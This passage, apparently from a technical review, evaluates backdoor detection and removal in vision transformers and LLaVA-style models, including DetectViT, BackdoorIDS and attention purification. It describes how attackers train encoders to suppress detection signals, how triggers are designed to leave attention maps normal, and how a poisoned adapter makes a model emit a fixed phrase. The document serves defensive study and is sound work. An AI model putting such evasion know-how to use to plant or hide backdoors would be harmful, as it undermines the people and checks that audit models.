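An alarm is therefore evidence that something unusual in the image has drawn the heads' attention, not that the model has a backdoor. This can be an advantage, since Huang and colleagues expect the scores to respond to adversarial examples too. But the false positive rates were measured only on ordinary photographs, and nobody has reported results for clean images with a bright sticker or logo pasted on.

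All four triggers in the main test were also optimized patterns. An ordinary pasted square may attract less attention.

When the attacker trained the BadVision encoder to keep the scores low, DetectViT caught none of the triggered images, and the attack still worked on 35% of them, down from 99% without this training. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call their signals "unavoidable fingerprints" of backdoors in vision transformers, arguing that suppressing them destroys the attack. But the attacker needs images that both fool the model and escape detection. Without the extra training, DetectViT flagged 96% of triggered images, so at most 4% could do both, compared with 35% after it. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker with three tries would get through about 73% of the time. For this attack, it would be fairer to say that the signals can be avoided, but at a lower success rate.

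Huang and colleagues say that DetectViT can't detect attacks whose trigger is a natural feature of some images rather than a crafted pattern. They also say it may not work on transformers without a class token, because it uses that token's attention.

### Masking the image bit by bit

The same six researchers had earlier proposed *BackdoorIDS*, which needs no calibration images because it compares an image with masked copies of itself. If a model attends almost only to the trigger, covering other parts of the image should hardly affect the encoder's output, or *embedding*, until the mask disables the trigger. Attention should then return to the rest of the image, and the embedding should change abruptly. In a clean image, the embedding should change gradually.

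The method has four steps:

1. Divide the image into 256 squares and cover them one after another in random order. Keep the first three quarters of the resulting sequence.
2. Run every copy through the encoder and save its embedding.
3. Average the cosine distances among the first five embeddings and multiply by a fixed factor, 50 for large models such as CLIP. The result is a radius.
4. Group the embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points lying within that radius of one another. Flag the image if there is more than one group.

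Suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.0004 apart on average. The radius is then 0.02, and a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two groups. If the average distance for a clean image is 0.004, the radius is 0.2 and the gradual changes stay within one group. (These numbers are invented.)

In its original tests, *BackdoorIDS* flagged 83% to 97% of triggered images and 17% to 28% of clean ones. For BadCLIP on a vision transformer, the rates were 95.84% and 25.76%. If the system rejects every flagged image, the share of clean images it classifies correctly drops from 61.39% to 46.92%. With a coarser grid of 64 squares, it flagged 86.4% of triggered images and only 6.67% of clean ones, so the default settings are probably not the best for this attack.

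Under DRUPE, the method missed 109 of 632 triggered images, but only 49% of the missed images received the target label, compared with 90% of the detected ones. The detection rate would therefore be higher if it counted only successful attacks.

When Huang and colleagues reran the method as a baseline for DetectViT, both methods caught about 96% of BadVision triggers, but the baseline flagged 15.96% of clean images, compared with 3.00% for DetectViT. The baseline caught only 5% of TrojViT triggers. Huang and colleagues say this is because a backdoor in the classification head leaves the embeddings of triggered and clean images indistinguishable. That can't be literally true, because the head's only input is the embedding. A more likely reason is that TrojViT spreads its trigger over several patches. Masking would remove these patches one at a time, so the embedding could change without a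 sudden jump.

*BackdoorIDS* is motivated by attention but doesn't use attention weights, and it detected 96% of triggered images on a ResNet-18, which has no attention layers. This result shows that a trigger can dominate an encoder's output until the trigger is covered, but it is only indirect evidence about attention.

### Vision-language models

In a model such as LLaVA, one can look for unusual attention in the language model as well as in the vision encoder. The vision encoder turns the picture into image tokens, and a small network called an *adapter* translates them for the language model, which reads them together with the user's prompt. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) backdoored the adapter by fine-tuning it on 3,000 examples, half of them with a trigger, so that the model would answer triggered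 images with a fixed phrase. Because the vision encoder was frozen, they looked at attention inside the language model.

In the middle layers, image tokens usually get much less attention than the prompt. With a trigger in the picture, attention moved from the prompt to the image tokens, and the tokens with the sharpest increase matched the trigger's location. Zhang and colleagues call this "attention stealing". For each head *h* in three middle layers, they take the token that is about to produce the next word and divide its attention to the image by its attention to the prompt:

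$$S^{h} = \frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}}\alpha^{h}_j}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{prompt}}\alpha^{h}_j}$$

They then measure how far all these ratios lie from their usual values on 200 clean examples:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_h\left(\frac{S^h-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)^2}$$

Suppose two heads each have a usual ratio of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a picture gives ratios of 1.2 and 0.6, these are 7 and 1 standard deviations above normal, and *d* is about 7.1. The defence flags a picture if its *d* is higher than that of 99% of the clean examples.

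In the main setting, it flagged every picture with a pasted patch, a blended trigger or an invisible trigger that differs from image to image. It also flagged 2% to 5% of clean pictures. With only 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, it still flagged at least 97% of triggered pictures. The threshold is set to flag about 1% of clean pictures, so here too the actual false positive rate was mostly higher than intended.

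#### Removing the suspicious tokens

After an alarm, the defence finds the image tokens that get more than 0.0001 of the attention in any head and blocks attention to them in all later layers. Across four datasets and six attacks, this cut the attack success rate from at least 92% to at most 4.74%. Removing a random 90% of the image tokens left the rate at nearly 100%, so the defence's effect depends on which tokens it blocks.

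The defence may remove more than the trigger. LLaVA's encoder produces 576 image tokens. If they shared 10% of a head's attention evenly, each would get 0.00017, which is above the cut-off. The defence could therefore be removing a large part of the picture, and the model may still work because earlier layers have already passed on the necessary information. A cut-off ten times higher also brought the ASR close to zero, which is better evidence that the high-attention tokens carry the backdoor.

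The ASR after random removal is surprisingly high. A 30-pixel patch in the corner of a 336-pixel image touches nine tokens, and removing 90% of tokens at random would remove all nine in about 39% of images. If only those tokens carried the trigger, the ASR should have dropped well below 100%. Perhaps the vision encoder had already spread the trigger's information to other tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the attention directly, leaving the image untouched. They gradually evened out the weights on the image tokens, and the backdoor stopped working once the weights were fully even. For this kind of model, that is more direct evidence that attention plays a causal role than switching off whole heads provides. It doesn't settle the question for an image classifier, which has no prompt to take attention from and whose relevant attention is inside the vision encoder.

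The defence in *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also begins with tokens that get abnormal attention. It filters them using cues from deeper layers, then sets the corresponding parts of the image embedding to zero. The paper reports that this usually replaces the attacker's output with a normal answer.

Zhang and colleagues tried to defeat their own defence by adding penalties to the attacker's training, such as ones to keep the ratios normal or to spread attention evenly over the image. The defence still flagged 92% to 100% of triggered pictures, and at most 7.4% of the attacks succeeded afterwards. They conclude that an attacker can't fully hide the shift in attention without destroying the backdoor. But in several of these tests the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time before the defence was applied, which suggests that the penalties had barely weakened it. A stronger penalty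 might have hidden more of the shift and left an attack that still worked some of the time, as happened with BadVision.

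## When do attention maps miss the trigger or point to the wrong place?

A defender who knows that an image carries a trigger may still not know which part to cover. Covering the brightest region of an attention map works only if that region is the trigger. Some triggers have no location, and sometimes the main object or a plain patch of sky is brighter on the map than the trigger.

### What counts as finding the trigger?

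The simplest measure is a *hit rate*, the share of triggered images in which the top-ranked region touches the trigger. A hit can still leave most of the trigger uncovered. IoU shows how well the two areas match, but not whether the region is too large or too small, so it helps to measure *recall* as well. This is the share of the trigger *T* that the top-ranked region *R* covers:

$$\mathrm{recall} = \frac{|R\cap T|}{|T|} $$

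Suppose the trigger is 30 by 30 pixels. A region of 60 by 60 pixels that contains it has a recall of 1 and an IoU of 0.25. A region of 15 by 15 pixels inside the trigger also has an IoU of 0.25, but its recall is only 0.25. Covering the large region hides the whole trigger, while covering the small one leaves three quarters of it visible.

An attention map can highlight a region even when an image has no trigger, so clean images need a separate measure. Blocking covers a region in every image, so its rate of false highlights on clean images is 100% by design. The important measure for blocking is how many correct labels it changes.

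Few results on vision transformers come in these forms. Subramanya and colleagues report the ASR after blocking, which is a rough substitute for a hit rate. Li's replication reports only ASR and accuracy after blocking. Yuan and colleagues show example maps, as do Li, Fu and colleagues in their work on robot policies. Both blocking studies report the change in accuracy on clean images, which is only indirect evidence of what the black square covered.

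### Testing heatmaps with known triggers

A backdoor is a useful test for heatmaps because the researcher knows which pixels changed the label. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) put backdoors in 36 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and tested seven heatmap methods. They ran an edge detector on each map and drew the smallest box around all the edges. They then measured the IoU between the box and the trigger, pasted the original pixels back inside the box, and counted how many images regained their true label.

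A defender couldn't do this, since only the researcher has the original pixels. But it avoids the side effects of a black square, so it is a cleaner test of the map.

With Grad-CAM and a grey square in the bottom right corner, the results were:

| Network | Trigger size in pixels | IoU | Images that regained their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 20 by 20 | 0.16 | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 40 by 40 | 0.59 | 100% |
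| ResNet50 | 60 by 60 | 0.74 | 92% |
| VGG16 | 20 by 20 | 0.26 | 63% |
| VGG16 | 40 by 40 | 0.17 | 13% |
| VGG16 | 60 by 60 | 0.22 | 24% |

ResNet50 with the smallest trigger and VGG16 with the middle one have almost the same IoU, but every image regained its label on ResNet50 and only 13% did on VGG16. Lin and colleagues explain that the boxes on ResNet50 covered the whole trigger, while those on VGG16 covered a small area inside it. A 50 by 50 box around a 20 by 20 trigger has an IoU of 0.16, as does a box of about 16 by 16 inside a 40 by 40 trigger. The defence can therefore succeed even when the map locates the trigger imprecisely and the IoU is low.

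These results also weaken the claim that heatmaps miss triggers in convolutional networks. Across the six ResNet50 models with a single target label, correcting the Grad-CAM box restored at least 91% of the labels in five models and 47% in the sixth. It probably helped that the triggers were visible during training, unlike those in the HTBA experiments, and that the boxes could be larger than the trigger.

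An alternative to Grad-CAM is to slide a patch over the image and watch the output, but Lin and colleagues found that how well this works depends heavily on the size of the trigger. On ResNet50 with triggers at random positions, their version restored 92% of labels for 20 by 20 triggers, 32% for 40 by 40 and 15% for 60 by 60. A small patch probably never hides enough of a large trigger to stop it working, so no position stands out. They used default settings, and a larger patch might have done better.

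Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, argue that the earlier test can't guarantee that the trigger alone changed the label, and that overlap is too coarse a measure. In their own test, they replace the *k* percent of pixels that a map ranks highest with those of the clean image, then measure the remaining ASR and the recall of the trigger. They compared nine methods on ResNets, and those that score individual pixels from gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method, whose results also varied more between networks.

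More visible triggers weren't easier to locate. The triggers worked on at least 98.7% of images at every level of visibility on all three datasets, so weak attacks can't be the reason. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network's weights don't need fine adjustment. The share of poisoned training images also made little difference to how easily triggers were located.

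They also found that the same method could do better or worse depending on whether it explained the raw class score or the probability, and on whether negative values counted as important. A defender who copies a heatmap method from a paper therefore also needs to copy these settings.

Both tests used only convolutional networks, so their scores don't carry over to attention maps. The procedure would work on a vision transformer with little change because it needs only a map, a known trigger and the clean version of each image.

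### When the trigger has no single location

WaNet warps the whole image slightly, so no region is the right one to cover. Subramanya and colleagues tried blocking on ViT-Base anyway, and compared it with a square in a random place:

| Blocking | ASR | Accuracy on clean source-class images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 63.2% |
| Random place | 39.6% | 64.0% |
| Guided by the attention map | 36.0% | 63.4% |

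They argue that the map still finds the region that contributes most to the target label. This may be true, but the effect is small. Across ten class pairs with 50 images each, 209 of 500 attacks succeeded without blocking, 198 with a random square blocked, and 180 with the square chosen by the map. Guided blocking therefore stopped 18 more attacks than random blocking, and chance could account for a good part of that difference.

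A 30-by-30-pixel square covers less than 2% of the image, so it leaves nearly all of the warp intact. If the model can recognize a stealthy trigger in each token separately, as *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* suggests, the uncovered tokens still provide plenty of evidence for the target label.

Recall can't measure a map's quality when the trigger *T* is the whole image, because it then equals the share of the image that the region covers. The top 10% of pixels always have a recall of 10%, whether the map is good or random. Yang and colleagues had a related problem with a faint trigger that differs from image to image. On ImageNet, correcting randomly chosen pixels could easily disable the trigger, so they left that dataset out of the test. Without a random control like the one for WaNet, a fall in ASR is weak evidence that a map has located the trigger.

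Faint blends are similar, except that attention heads may respond to them in different ways, which an averaged map can hide.

### When the trigger is split between patches

When a trigger lies across several patches, the attention on it is split among them, so the brightest patch in the map can be somewhere else. In an invented example, the trigger covers parts of four neighbouring patches, each with 8% of the attention, while a patch on a bike's wheel has 12% and the patches around the wheel have 2% each. The brightest patch is the one on the wheel, even though the trigger's patches have 32% in total.

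Adding up the values in a 2 by 2 window fixes this, because the window on the trigger totals 32% and the best window on the wheel totals 18%. Subramanya and colleagues smoothed their maps this way, but Li used the single brightest point, which may have made that version miss some triggers. Smoothing can't help if the trigger's patches aren't bright in the map at all, as seems to have happened when Yuan and colleagues shifted their white square off the patch grid.

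A square placed slightly off the trigger can also fail to stop the backdoor, because the uncovered part may be enough to activate it. A 30 by 30 square that lands one patch to the side of a 30 by 30 trigger covers 47% of it, and one that is also one patch too low covers 22%. In one AlexNet example from Lin and colleagues, the box matched a small trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels outside it still kept the model from giving the right label.

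When a trigger consists of several separate patches, a single square can hide only one of them or a few close neighbours. Drawing one box around all the bright areas of the attention map would also work poorly, because trigger patches in opposite corners would make the box almost as large as the image.

Attackers can also design triggers to leave the attention map looking normal, as Wang, Wang and Jing (2025) do in *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*.

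### Bright patches in plain background

Vision transformers sometimes give a lot of attention to patches with almost nothing in them. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these bright spots in attention maps to tokens whose final vectors are about ten times as long as the others. Such tokens made up 2.37% of the total in the largest DINOv2 model, a transformer trained without labels. They appeared around the middle layers, mostly at patches that look like their neighbours.

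Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one token at a time to find out what these *high-norm* tokens contain. On photographs of aircraft, classification accuracy was 79.1% with a high-norm token and 17.1% with an ordinary patch token. High-norm tokens were much worse for predicting where the patch had been in the image, with 22.8% accuracy against 41.7% for ordinary tokens. The researchers conclude that the model reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

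A heatmap still shows such a token at its original position. On a 14 by 14 grid, 2.37% is four or five patches, about the area of a small trigger, so a defender could easily mistake these bright patches for a trigger. Covering them would leave the real trigger in place, and the model could presumably store its information in another plain patch.

The stored information might even include the trigger's content, which a high-norm token could collect in a middle layer and pass to the class token later. A last-layer map would then highlight the sky even though the trigger caused the error. Attention rollout might trace part of this path back to the trigger. The experiments on high-norm tokens did not test this possibility because they used ordinary images.

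#### Which models have them?

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but even mid-sized DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models had them. The original DINO had none. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed most of this in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and also found high-norm tokens in a small DeiT-III. So a defender can't assume that a model of ViT-Base size is free of such tokens.

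They also found bright spots in attention maps that did not correspond to high-norm tokens. In the large version of DINOv2, one patch dominated the attention map although its token had an ordinary norm. Removing high-norm tokens from a map would therefore miss some false highlights. It might also remove the trigger, if the trigger's token had a high norm.

Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in Swin and PVT, two transformers that process an image at several scales. But in Swin these tokens formed clusters that followed the image's content, and in one PVT model they weren't concentrated in redundant areas. Neither network has a class token, so an attention map has to average over all the query tokens.

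#### Can a defender get rid of them?

Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called *registers*, which belong to no part of the image and give the model somewhere else to store information. One register was enough to remove the visible bright spots. With four registers, ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.1 points or improved. An algorithm that finds objects without labels did much better with two of the three models. On one collection of photographs, its score rose from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III and from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

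A defender who has downloaded a finished model can't add registers without retraining it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids the retraining by finding the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and editing their activations while the model runs. A defender would need to check that the edit doesn't also suppress the model's response to the trigger.

Newer models may produce misleading attention maps less often. *ViT-5* (2026) describes a revised transformer design with four registers by default, and reports that its class token attends more accurately to meaningful parts of the image. However, *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) finds that registers reduce high-norm tokens without removing the root cause of misleading maps, so a model with registers can still highlight the wrong place.

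### When the object is brightest

On a clean image, a good map for the predicted class should highlight the object, so blocking the highlighted region covers part of the object and lowers accuracy. On a triggered image, the map can also highlight the object more strongly than the trigger. Blocking then covers the object and can raise the ASR, as it did for ResNet50 on the mountain bikes.

By contrast, when the map falsely highlights the background of a clean image, such as a patch of empty sky, covering that patch rarely changes the label. A map that always highlighted empty sky would keep clean accuracy near its normal level but stop no attacks. A small drop in clean accuracy is therefore no evidence that the map can find triggers.

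The two problems may also overlap. Nishankar and colleagues found rollout's brightest pixel outside the object in some clean photographs. Background patches with high attention could explain some of these cases, although nobody checked the tokens.

An unchanged label after blocking isn't a reliable sign of a miss, because the label of a clean image usually doesn't change either. The defender could also cover the second- and third-brightest regions, but this would hide more of the object in every clean image.

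### What to expect for each kind of trigger

In the table below, "measured" means somebody observed the result in a backdoored vision transformer, unless otherwise noted. Many measurements come from a single model or a few example maps.

| Image | What a map can be expected to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted square that fills one patch | A bright spot on the trigger | Measured, in example maps by Yuan and colleagues (possibly from a clean model) |
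| Pasted square across several patches, hidden during training | The trigger as the brightest region in most successful attacks | Measured indirectly, by blocking in Subramanya and colleagues |
| White square shifted off the patch grid | No visible bright spot in an averaged map | Measured, in example maps by Yuan and colleagues (possibly from a clean model) |
| Several separate trigger patches | Several bright spots, which one square can't cover | Inferred |
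| Faint blend over the whole image | No location, and little change in an averaged map | Measured, in example maps by Yuan and colleagues (possibly from a clean model) |
| Slight warp of the whole image | No location, and a top region that matters little more than a random one | Measured, by blocking in Subramanya and colleagues |
| Faint pattern that differs from image to image | No location | Inferred |
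| Trigger designed to leave attention unchanged | Nothing unusual | Measured, in example maps by Wang and colleagues |
| Pasted trigger, in a model with high-attention background patches | The trigger competing with bright spots in plain areas | Inferred from clean images |
| No trigger | The object, or plain background in some models | Measured, in clean models |
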